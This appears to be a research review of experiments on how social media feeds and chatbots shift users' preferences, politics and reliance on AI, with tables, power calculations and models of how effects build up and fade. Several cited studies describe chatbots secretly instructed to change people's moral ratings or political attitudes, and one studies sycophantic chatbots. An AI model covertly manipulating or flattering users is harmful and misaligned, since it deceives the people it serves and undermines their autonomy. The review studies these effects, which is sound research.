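The re-ranking result and the result of Meta's chronological-feed trial can both be right, though an academic quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw the first as a direct challenge to the second. Switching Facebook to a chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have had offsetting effects on hostility. The re-ranking extension changed the amount of hostile political content and left most of the feed alone.

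### What each method controls

| Method | What researchers control | What they cannot control or see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tab on X | Which of X's own feeds people use | Which posts cause the effect, changes X makes during the trial, and most participants' compliance |
| Browser extension | How prominent one kind of post is | Posts that X never sends to participants, and use of X on phones |
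| Partnership with Meta | The ranking itself, with the company's records of use | Designs the company rejects, and other changes it makes to the feed |

Researchers who want to know whether X shifted its users' politics need to test X's own algorithm, with all its side effects. A browser extension is better for testing whether a particular kind of content would shift users' politics on any platform that promoted it.

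Extensions also restrict who can take part. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a desktop computer, were willing to install the software and had feeds with at least 5% political or social content. Two-thirds of those who finished were Democrats. However, the extension recorded what participants saw, so the study relied less on self-reports than the tab trial did.

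### Longer trials and custom feeds

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered a plan for a much longer and larger extension trial, which would alter what people see on Facebook, X and Reddit from the end of August 2024 to March 2025. The team expected to recruit about 15,000 people and keep at most 12,000 to the end. Each participant would use one of several altered feeds or join a control group twice as large as any treatment group. Surveys at the start, middle and end would measure affective polarization, empathy between parties, support for partisan violence and mental health.

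Three surveys over about seven months could show whether an effect grows, levels off or fades while exposure continues, which a ten-day trial can't. But testing several feeds leaves fewer people in each group. With five altered feeds, for example, 12,000 finishers would leave about 1,700 in each treatment group and 3,400 in the control group. The minimum detectable effect would then be about 0.08 SD before adjusting for earlier answers. The planned outcomes are also mostly about hostility and well-being, so the trial would not detect a general shift in policy priorities like the one on X.

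Researchers can also run feed experiments without the platform's help on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, because it lets outsiders build feeds that other people can use. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes an eight-week trial there comparing a feed that maximises engagement, a chronological feed and one meant to represent users' views more evenly. Researchers who write the ranking algorithm themselves know exactly how it works and when it changes, which nobody outside the company could know in the trials on X.

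## Trials that follow chatbot users for weeks

In a chatbot trial, researchers assign people to conversations, much as they assign people to rankings in a feed experiment. They can choose the topic, the model and its instructions, and ask participants the same questions before and after the conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that followed chatbot users for three to 12 weeks. Those studies mostly measured loneliness, closeness to the chatbot and dependence on it. In one study, which OpenAI took part in, researchers also asked participants whom they wanted to talk to.

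### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which 981 people agreed to talk with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive daily prompts about personal matters, receive daily prompts about non-personal matters, or talk about anything. They also varied whether people typed or spoke. Fang and colleagues had reported other outcomes of the same trial in 2025, including loneliness and how much participants socialised.

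At the start and end of the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and could tick more than one. The share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended heavily on the assigned topic.

| Assigned topic | Conversations classed as emotional support | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
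|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 43.1% | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 9.6% | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | Almost none | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open-ended group, and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. The 12.8-point difference between the personal and non-personal groups is about 0.29 SD, which is large compared with most effects from deactivation and feed experiments. Compared with the non-personal group, the fall in choosing a human was significantly larger in the personal group but not in the open-ended group.

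The open-ended group is the most informative about ordinary use, because nobody told its members to confide in a chatbot. Fewer than a tenth of their conversations, or roughly three in a month of daily chats, were about emotional support. Yet their preference for AI rose almost as much as that of people who had about 12 such conversations. Either a few of these conversations are enough to raise the preference, or something else about talking freely with a chatbot also raises it.

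Shi and colleagues analyzed the conversations and found that people whose feelings the chatbot validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, with odds about twice as high for each extra standard deviation of validation. But validation wasn't randomly assigned. People who were already warming to the chatbot may have told it more about their feelings, which gave it more to validate. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe the same difficulty outside trials. A person who becomes more isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of it, or may use it because she is isolated, or both.

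### No group went without AI

Everybody in the 28-day trial used ChatGPT every day, so there were no non-users to compare them with. The rise from 25.4% to 31.9% could be partly due to other events that month, such as news about chatbots, a wish to please the researchers, or the effect of answering the same question twice.

The non-personal group partly controls for news coverage and repeated questions, which would have affected its members too. Their preference hardly moved, so the trial is fairly good evidence that talking freely or personally with a chatbot makes people more willing to choose one for personal matters than talking with it about non-personal topics does. The trial can't show how a month of chatbot use compares with no chatbot use. For example, if people who didn't use a chatbot would have become three points less willing to confide in one, then even the non-personal conversations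 had an effect.

Other trials have the same gap. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot used summaries of their earlier sessions, and another's used a profile based on a long survey they had filled in. The control group's chatbot was given no information about them.

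Across all three groups, participants became more accepting of people who turn to chatbots. On the rating scale, approval rose by 0.17 points for seeking advice, about 0.45 for seeking care, 0.47 for friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information. Akbulut and colleagues attribute changes of this kind mainly to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but every group had sessions, so they can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of taking part in a five-day study about chatbots.

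The randomised comparison in their trial tested personalization. People whose chatbot had information about them became slightly less approving of seeking advice from chatbots than the control group, by 0.22 points with memory and 0.15 with the survey profile. These comparisons were exploratory and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of tests, but they don't support the idea that a chatbot needs information about its users to change their attitudes towards it.

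After five days, the control and memory groups also reported feeling less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group reported no such fall for friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on survey answers feels more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend. The comparison between groups supports an effect of the survey profile on comfort with asking experts (0.30 points). But because the trial had no group without AI, it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall in the other two groups.

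A control group that talks to a chatbot is sometimes the right choice. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether dialogue with AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, the control group chatted with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. This separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of having a conversation. Whether chatbots change what a population wants is a broader question, because without chatbots people would spend that time on something else.

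### Two weeks without AI

A deactivation trial comes closest to having a group without AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and 319, the control group, to stop for one day. The 2020 Facebook trial had a similar control group. The researchers' software blocked more than 30 AI assistants, so people couldn't easily switch to another chatbot.

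Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the control group. They also saw more people in person (0.18 SD) and felt better supported (0.10 SD). The difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks. Their emotional state, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly. The loneliness estimate is smaller than the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect, about 0.13 SD, so it may well be too high.

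Some participants in the deactivation trial said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, although only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned this. This fits the 28-day trial, where people who confided in a chatbot became less likely to name a human as someone they would talk to. But participants in the deactivation trial may have turned to other people only because the chatbot was blocked, so their answers do not show that they wanted more human contact.

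People's preferences are clearer once they are free to choose again. Two weeks after the trial, people who had stopped using AI for longer reported spending less time with it than the control group did, by 0.43 SD. But in the ChatGPT usage records that 326 people agreed to share, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. The records cover fewer people and only one product, so they don't refute the self-reports. Still, the trial offers only weak evidence that two weeks without AI reduced people's desire for it.

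Shi and colleagues had no behavioural records to compare with their participants' answers. They acknowledge that people who choose a chatbot in a survey may not take a real problem to one. That warning should be taken seriously because, in the deactivation trial, people's reported use changed much more than their measured use.

The trial also found that stopping reduced loneliness more, relative to the control group, among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The amount of time they spent with AI each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues think AI may become a bigger part of people's routines over time. However, the trial did not randomize when people joined, so early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

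### Who is left at the end

Talking to a chatbot every day for a month is demanding, and many participants stop. The OpenAI trial enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 1,911 completed the first survey. The researchers lost or excluded 1,558 people, including 644 who missed too many daily tasks, 535 who had not completed a first or last survey, and 113 who used the chatbot too little or not at all. The remaining 981 were 39% of those enrolled.

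Dropout matters most when it depends on the treatment. Someone who dislikes confiding in a machine is more likely to give up on four weeks of personal prompts than on four weeks of questions about history. The personal group would then end up with a larger share of people who like chatbots.

The starting preferences suggest that selective dropout may have occurred. On day 1, 31.6% of the people analysed in the personal group chose AI, compared with 24.9% in the open-ended group and 20.2% in the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time. Selective dropout would explain the order if the most AI-friendly people remained in the group that had to confide in AI, though the differences could still be due to chance.

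The effect of topic remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, with the odds of choosing AI at the end about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group. If the starting gap was due to chance, it should have worked against this result, because a group that starts unusually high by chance tends to fall back. Selective dropout is harder to dismiss, because people who give the same first answer can differ in how open they are to changing their minds. If the personal group lost its most reluctant members, those who remained would warm to AI more easily.

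Excluding people who did not follow the instructions probably inflates the estimate too. If the 930 people who completed the first survey but are missing from the analysis did not change, and were spread evenly across the groups, the difference between the personal and non-personal groups would shrink from 12.8 points to about 6.6. An intention-to-treat analysis would need final answers from those people, including those who gave up in the first week.

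Shorter trials lose fewer participants. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session of the Google DeepMind study, 999 finished all five, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly between the groups. In a follow-up after their trial ended, Zhao and colleagues reached 76% of the people who had stopped for two weeks but only 66% of the control group. The difference in loneliness at that point was 0.16 SD, larger than during the trial. The lasting effect may be real, but unequal dropout could have produced part of it, for instance if people who had enjoyed the break were more willing to answer another survey.

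Mitchell and colleagues add that people may talk differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that those who agree to be recorded aren't typical users. Both problems are probably worst for personal topics. Someone who would tell a chatbot about her divorce may choose a milder topic when a research team will have the transcript, so a trial could underestimate the effects of private use.

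### Learning about chatbots or coming to prefer them

Someone who starts taking personal matters to a chatbot during a trial may only have learned that it responds like a good listener. In that case, she still wants to be heard out, as she did before the trial.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that help distinguish such learning from preference drift. In each, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6, and the combined analysis covers 944 people.

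Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person. Judging by the group sizes, 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the human group had preferred AI at the start, so the preference for AI rose by only about 2 points after talking with an AI and fell by about 17 points after talking with a person. The exact changes are uncertain because the wording differed slightly, with only the later question mentioning a stranger, but most of the gap seems to come from people who found talking to another person better than they had feared.

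Participants' ratings of their partners support the reading that people corrected their expectations and their choices changed as a result. Before the conversation, people who preferred AI expected a human listener to be much more judgmental. After five minutes with a human, participants rated their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected, on a seven-point scale. Those who talked with an AI raised their rating of its emotional support by 1.07 points.

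Learning could also explain why the open-ended group in the 28-day trial moved almost as far as the personal group. A few conversations are enough to learn that a chatbot can respond kindly to bad news. If confiding in AI gradually reduced the desire for human company, the personal group, which confided four times as often, should have moved considerably further, although the trial was too small to measure that difference precisely.

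Researchers could test this by giving half of the non-personal group a single conversation about a personal matter on the last day, before the final survey. If these people caught up with the personal group, one experience would be enough to explain the shift, and if they didn't, an effect had built up over the month. Researchers could also ask how much people value certain things for their own sake, such as being known by someone who remembers their childhood, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

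Learning can still have a lasting effect on what people want. Someone who takes her worries to a chatbot has fewer chances to find out that her friends are less judgmental than she thinks. But the trial measured participants' preferences only at the end of a month of daily use, so it can't show whether the change would have lasted through a month without the chatbot.

### Moral judgments after a brief conversation

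A much smaller experiment tested something closer to values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral the acts in various scenarios were, from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor work. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. Participants rated the same scenarios again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated them once more about two weeks later.

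The chatbot had instructions to argue for leniency when a participant's first rating of an act was above 5, and for strictness when it was below 5. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Among the 26 people with a low first rating and complete data, the average for the low-rated scenarios rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for initially high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The average for the neutral scenarios stayed close to 5.5 throughout.

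Regression to the mean is a rival explanation. An unusually low rating partly reflects mood or haste, so the same person's next rating will tend to be higher even if nobody tries to persuade her, and an unusually high rating will tend to be followed by a lower one. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, persuasion would move ratings in the same direction as regression. The steady average in the neutral condition doesn't rule out regression, since rises in low ratings and falls in high ones could cancel out.

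The sizes of the shifts also fit regression to the mean, which moves scores in proportion to their distance from the average. The average first rating was about 6.1, and by the follow-up, low ratings had moved 52% of the way to that average and high ones 47%, which are roughly equal proportions. Regression might also explain why the shifts were slightly larger after two weeks, since people are likely to repeat their first answer while they still remember it. Teng and colleagues write that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. The clearest design would have randomized the direction of the chatbot's argument, so that it sometimes tried to raise a rating of 7 to 8.

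Even if the shifts are real, calling them changes in moral values overstates the finding. Participants judged the same few scenarios each time, so the study did not test whether a more lenient view of one manager extended to favouritism in general. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers moved a little at first, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later. The claim that people did not notice the influence is based on their finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, not on asking them whether they had noticed it.

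### Covert arguments and unintended drift

Outside a laboratory, a chatbot can argue for a position only when the subject comes up. In November 2026, researchers reported an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 people. Covert arguments by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which the effect of an overt conversation shrank to between a third and a half of its original size after a month. A third of 0.36 SD would be 0.12 SD, which is still larger than the covert effect.

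The size of a covert effect depends on how often the topic arises:

average effect = share of people who meet the arguments × effect on those people.

The average effect would be about 0.034 SD if fewer than one participant in ten discussed the topic and the arguments moved those few as much as an overt conversation would. It would be the same if every participant met the arguments but was moved a tenth as much. In the first case, the average effect would grow as more people brought such topics to chatbots, while in the second, wider use would add little.

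Most ordinary use gives a chatbot few openings to argue about political issues. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which practical guidance accounted for 28.8% of use, looking for information for 24.4% and writing for 23.9%. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. A chatbot that someone consults about spreadsheets has little chance to argue about immigration, at least without being noticed. The Hong Kong experiment suggests that concealment alone doesn't make arguments weak. Its chatbot also hid its purpose, and ratings moved a good deal, but each conversation was about the scenario being rated. The strength of this evidence depends on how well regression to the mean can be ruled out as the cause of the shift.

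The small effect of covert persuasion is somewhat reassuring about unintended drift. If a chatbot that deliberately argues for a position moves attitudes by 0.034 SD in eight weeks, enough to raise support for a proposal from 50% to about 51.4%, a chatbot with a slight, unintended lean should usually move them less over the same period.

This is only limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, an unplanned lean can affect many topics at once and continue past eight weeks, while a persuasion experiment has to pick some topics. Second, a lean that moved opinion by a third as much would be very hard to detect. Detecting a shift of 0.01 SD would take about 56,000 people in each of two groups, even if their earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, and that is far more than any chatbot trial described here had. Detecting even 0.034 SD with a single question would take about 4,900 people per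 group. The whole field experiment had fewer people than that, so a study of its size has to pool several measurements to estimate such an effect precisely.

People are also exposed to AI outside conversations. A writing assistant that suggests how to finish a sentence can favor one view of whatever the user is writing about. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how a chat's history affects later requests, cites research in which opinionated writing assistance shifted both the views people expressed in their text and their attitudes afterwards. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased assistants shifted attitudes on social issues even when users had been warned about the bias. Writers who accept a suggestion present its argument as their own, which may make them more likely to believe it. For population-level drift, the important questions are how often people use such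 assistance to write about contested issues and whether the shift lasts after they finish writing.

AI summaries in search engines reach even more people. CITP cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said they see them at least sometimes. Because the summaries appear by default, people can read them without trusting chatbots or choosing to use one. Researchers could study their effects much as they studied hostile posts on X, with a browser extension that hides the summaries from a random half of participants for several months. The trial would have a real comparison group, since people can search the web without summaries, but researchers would have to ask participants about preferences as well as facts.

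### Why preferences about AI may move more easily

In these trials, preferences about AI shifted by about 0.29 SD after a month of personal conversations, while attitudes shifted by 0.034 SD over two months when a chatbot covertly argued about them. The two figures come from different kinds of experiment, so they aren't directly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

The main one is that every conversation with a chatbot is an experience of AI, while only a few are about politics. Someone who tells ChatGPT about an argument with her sister learns something about confiding in ChatGPT, whatever it says in reply. This can happen even if the chatbot never mentions itself and nobody designed it to promote its own use. The experience does have to be relevant, however, since a month of non-personal conversations didn't make people keener to discuss personal matters with AI.

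People also have less experience of confiding in AI than of politics. In the 28-day trial, 70.9% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. If people judge something by the average of their experiences, a new experience counts for more when they have had few before. Suppose someone has confided in a chatbot twice and rated each conversation 3 out of 10. A third conversation that she rates 9 would raise her average to 5. If she had already had 200 conversations rated 3, it would raise her average to only 3.03. Most adults have spent years hearing about taxes and parties, both from people they know and from the news, so a chatbot's argument is one of many they have heard.

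The measures differ too. A participant can tick both "chatbot" and "human", so she gives up nothing by adding AI to the list. Changing sides on abortion or voting for another party may mean disagreeing with her family. Participants paid to use ChatGPT every day can also guess that the researchers are interested in their opinion of it, and may be tempted to give the answer they think the researchers want.

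Political opinions can still shift when the conversation is about politics. In the experiments Vanguard describes, one short conversation with a partisan chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. The contrast may therefore depend less on how firmly people hold a preference than on how often it comes up in ordinary chatbot use.

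If learning is the main cause, the shift towards AI should slow as people become familiar with chatbots, and those who already confide in them should change least. If the preference instead reinforces itself, people who come to prefer AI for personal matters will have more personal conversations with it, and the gap between them and other users should keep widening. The OpenAI trial recorded how often participants had used chatbots before the trial, so a first check would be to compare how much new and experienced users shifted towards AI.

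## Why a study of a few weeks can miss slow change

The feed and chatbot trials described so far mostly lasted between a few days and three months, while people use feeds and chatbots for years. Most experiments on persuasion are even shorter. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* includes a review of a decade of experiments in the journal *PNAS* that showed people material such as videos or texts and then measured their opinions or decisions. The median exposure lasted 101 seconds. A short trial can measure an effect that appears quickly and then stays level, but if exposure moves preferences slightly every month for years, the trial measures only the beginning of the change.

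### How many people it takes to detect a slow drift

Suppose AI exposure moves a population's preferences by 0.05 SD a year. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. Over ten years the shift would reach 0.5 SD, enough to raise support for a proposal from 50% to 69%. Over six weeks it would be about 0.006 SD (0.05 × 6/52).

The formula for the minimum detectable effect can be rearranged to give the number of people needed in each group:

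*n* = 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in SD and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. For the six-week shift this gives about 470,000 people per group, or 940,000 in total. If participants' earlier answers explain half the variation in their later ones, the total falls to about 470,000.

| Length of trial | Drift by the end | People needed in total | If earlier answers explain half the variance |
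|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.006 SD | 940,000 | 470,000 |
| Three months | 0.0125 SD | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| One year | 0.05 SD | 12,500 | 6,300 |
| Three years | 0.15 SD | 1,400 | 700 |

The Facebook part of the 2020 advertising trial had 36,906 participants. The trial that reduced like-minded content could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD, more than three times the six-week drift. Doubling a trial's length cuts the number of participants needed to a quarter, so running a trial for longer helps much more than adding participants.

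A trial with a million people would also have trouble with small errors that do not matter in ordinary studies. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, warn that the smaller an effect, the more likely it is to be entirely an artefact. Suppose 1% of the exposed group drops out, and those people would have scored 0.6 SD above everyone else. Their absence would lower the group's average by 0.006 SD, enough to hide six weeks of upward drift.

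### A model of build-up and fading

The table assumes that every week's effect lasts forever. A more realistic model lets part of it fade. Suppose each week of exposure adds *b* to the shift in a person's preferences, and a share *r* of the existing shift survives to the following week. The effect is *b* after one week, *b* + *br* after two, and *b* + *br* + *br*² after three. After *k* weeks the sum is

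effect = *b*(1 − *r*ᵏ) / (1 − *r*).

Over the weeks, *r*ᵏ shrinks towards zero and the effect approaches *b*/(1 − *r*), the level at which each week's new exposure only replaces what has faded. The next table, whose figures are also illustrative, keeps *b* at 0.005 SD and changes only how much of the effect survives from week to week.

| Share surviving each week | After one week | After six weeks | After one year | Long run |
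|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 SD | 0.010 SD | 0.010 SD | 0.010 SD |
| 0.8 | 0.005 SD | 0.018 SD | 0.025 SD | 0.025 SD |
| 0.98 | 0.005 SD | 0.029 SD | 0.163 SD | 0.25 SD |

All three effects look the same after the first week. If half of the accumulated effect survives each week, a six-week study can detect nearly all of the long-run effect, which is very small. If 98% survives, the effect after six weeks is 0.029 SD, about 11% of the eventual 0.25 SD.

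The share of the long-run effect that a trial captures is 1 − *r*ᵏ, which does not depend on *b*. Researchers who know how quickly effects fade can therefore use a null result to put an upper limit on the long-run effect. The like-minded trial lasted about 13 weeks. An effect just large enough for that trial to detect would level off at about 0.02 SD if 80% of it survives each week, about 0.08 SD if 98% survives, and about 0.30 SD if 99.5% survives. The more slowly effects fade, the weaker the null result is as evidence against a large long-run effect.

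The model also treats stopping exposure as the reverse of starting it. The trial on X suggests this is wrong in at least one case, since switching the algorithm on changed attitudes but switching it off did not.

### How quickly persuasion fades

Two large studies published in December 2025 give a rough estimate of *r* for political persuasion by chatbots. In the British study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed some participants again a month after GPT-4o had tried to persuade them in conversation. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. David Rand, a senior author on the study, gave a higher figure of around half in the Vanguard report. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the American study, reports that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

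If effects fade by the same proportion every week, *r* is between about 0.78 and 0.82 according to these figures. A trial with six weeks of steady exposure would then capture 70 to 76% of the long-run effect using the British figures, and 78% using the American one. Even if half the effect remained after a month, as Rand said, the trial would capture 62%.

This is a serious objection to the idea that short trials miss most of the change. With *r* at 0.8, the long-run effect is only five times the first week's effect, and most of it appears within six weeks. If chatbots and feeds influence people mainly through arguments whose effects fade this quickly, years of exposure would change preferences little more than a few months would.

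OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports even faster fading in a test of the company's voice model. The experiment measured hypothetical party preferences among more than 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. A week later, the measured effect size was 0.8% for conversations with the AI and −0.72% for recorded AI audio clips, both close to zero. If effects always disappeared within a week, even a two-week trial would show almost the whole long-run effect.

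### What was left after ten months

A longer follow-up suggests that some of the effect fades much more slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with British policy proposals, then had an AI or a human argue for one of the proposals in a text conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations (median ten months), 2,782 people rated the proposals again.

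The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Fading at a constant rate can't explain the AI result. If 42% of the effect survived each month, only about 0.002 of the original 12.9 points would be left after ten months. Even after five months, the shortest gap in the follow-up, about 0.17 points would be left, which is below the 95% confidence interval (0.4 to 3.3 points). A large part of the effect seems to disappear within weeks, while a smaller part lasts for months.

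This comparison combines studies that used different AI models and issues. The follow-up was not preregistered, and about three in ten of the original participants did not return. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates in the AI and human groups, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders remained when they checked for uneven dropout. They also argue that an effect lasting months is unlikely to come from participants telling researchers what they want to hear.

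It's less clear that the lasting part was a change in preferences. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so some of what lasted may be remembered information. The same project included a test that came closer to measuring preferences, in which people chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking with the AI initially raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. When people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

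### A small lasting part can outweigh the rest

Suppose the 14% of the effect that remained after ten months is permanent, and the rest fades quickly enough to leave 39% of the total after one month, the middle of the British range. Each week of exposure again adds 0.005 SD, of which 0.0007 SD is permanent. After six weeks the total effect would be about 0.018 SD, most of it temporary. After five years it would be about 0.20 SD, nearly all of it permanent.

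The permanent part alone grows by 0.036 SD a year, not far below the steady drift assumed in the power calculation. The five-year total is very sensitive to the permanent share, however. The confidence interval for the ten-month effect allows a share from about 3% to 26%, which would put the total between roughly 0.06 and 0.34 SD. If the part treated as permanent is actually fading slowly, the total would eventually level off.

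A follow-up survey after a six-week trial, taken once the temporary part of the effect had faded, would need around 1.8 million people to detect the roughly 0.004 SD that remained. The lasting part has to build up over a long exposure before a study of realistic size can detect it.

Slow drift therefore needs some part of each effect to persist, or something that keeps renewing it. Habits can sustain an effect, because someone used to asking a chatbot for advice every evening keeps returning to it without new persuasion. New contacts can too, as with the activist accounts that people on X may have kept following. Identity may also sustain an effect, since a man who has told his friends he is a vegetarian has a reason to remain one after he has forgotten the video that convinced him.

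Feedback between preferences and exposure can also make a quickly fading effect last. Li and colleagues describe an idea from media research called reinforcing spirals, in which people choose content that fits their interests, and the content then strengthens those interests and influences what they choose next. In the model, this means that a larger existing shift leads to a larger weekly addition. If the extra addition equals a share *f* of the existing shift, the long-run effect becomes

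*b* / (1 − *r* − *f*),

provided *r* + *f* is below 1. With *b* at 0.005 SD, *r* at 0.8 and no feedback, the effect levels off at 0.025 SD. With *f* at 0.15, it levels off at 0.10 SD, and six weeks show only about a quarter of it.

An experiment with a single conversation mostly leaves out this feedback, because the chatbot does not choose what the person sees afterwards. How quickly the conversation's effect fades could therefore be a poor guide to the effect of spending years with a feed that learns from every click. But Li and colleagues note that spirals don't always escalate, because other experiences can weaken them.

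### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have long debated whether small effects add up. Funder and Ozer defend small effects with an example from Robert Abelson's 1985 study of professional baseball, which found that a player's batting skill correlates at only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat. Yet a typical player bats about 550 times a season, and a team whose players hit successfully 30% of the time will probably do far better than one whose players do so 20% of the time.

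Funder and Ozer apply the same reasoning to social life. In their example, an agreeable student has 20 conversations a day and a slight advantage in each, equivalent to a correlation of 0.05. She has 550 conversations in less than a month, by which time her advantage should be as noticeable as a good batter's at the end of a season. Funder and Ozer assumed the 0.05 correlation, but they call it conservative.

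A difference of about 0.10 SD between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of 0.05 between group membership and later answers. Funder and Ozer call an effect of that size very small for a single event but potentially important in the "not-very long run". Most effects on political attitudes in the feed and deactivation trials were smaller than that, so they would need even more repetition to matter.

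The baseball example doesn't transfer easily to preferences. A hit stays in the season's statistics, while a change in preference can fade before the next exposure. The example also depends on every turn at bat being equally informative about skill, but people may stop reacting to a message they have heard many times.

Funder and Ozer recognise that repeated effects can level off, reverse or disappear, but add that the consequences can accumulate even when the effects don't. In their example, a tiring job makes someone slightly more irritable each evening, and although she recovers by morning, two years of arguments may damage her marriage. A temporary change in preferences could also have lasting consequences. If a chatbot makes a woman value her career more for one week, and she accepts a job abroad that week, she may later value her career no more than before but still live in another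 country. Her new colleagues and routines could then change what she wants.

In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues reply to such defences of small effects. They agree that researchers should not dismiss an effect just because it is small, but object to assuming that it will grow. They found that 31 of the 48 articles citing another prominent defence used it to argue that some effect was important, and that none considered arguments that the effect might be unimportant.

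Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that an effect will accumulate to explain why the forces working against accumulation will be weaker. They name three that matter especially for preference drift:

- **Habituation** means that people react less to each repetition. Suppose nothing fades, but each week adds only 90% as much as the week before. Starting from 0.005 SD, the total would never exceed 0.05 SD, and six weeks would already show almost half of it.
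- **Counteracting responses** occur when people push back. Someone who notices that her feed is full of posts from one party may start looking for the other side's arguments.
- **Homeostasis** means that people return to a stable set point, as they often do in happiness after a change in their lives. A small nudge would then fade unless it were large enough to move the set point itself.

They also warn that a study may begin at the wrong stage of a process. If researchers study managers and employees who have worked together for years, they miss how the relationship formed. Trials that recruit long-time users of Facebook or ChatGPT have the same weakness.

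*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* points out that a measurement at a single time can miss an effect that appears only later. In this debate, Anvari and colleagues have the stronger position on the burden of proof, since a claim that effects accumulate is a claim about *b* and *r* over time, which researchers can test. But people who cite a six-week null result as evidence that nothing will happen in ten years are assuming that effects fade or that people habituate, and they should have to show this too.

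### Measuring the build-up directly

Some trials now measure people repeatedly while exposure continues. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive conversations in which participants discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same AI model over four weeks. The researchers recorded persuasion after each session, so others can check whether later conversations had less effect than earlier ones, as they would if participants became habituated.

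*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that, unlike the 28-day ChatGPT trial, included a group with no AI sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to that group or to a chatbot that was sycophantic, challenging or neutral. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal problems they chose. Every week, participants reported whether they preferred AI or humans for personal advice.

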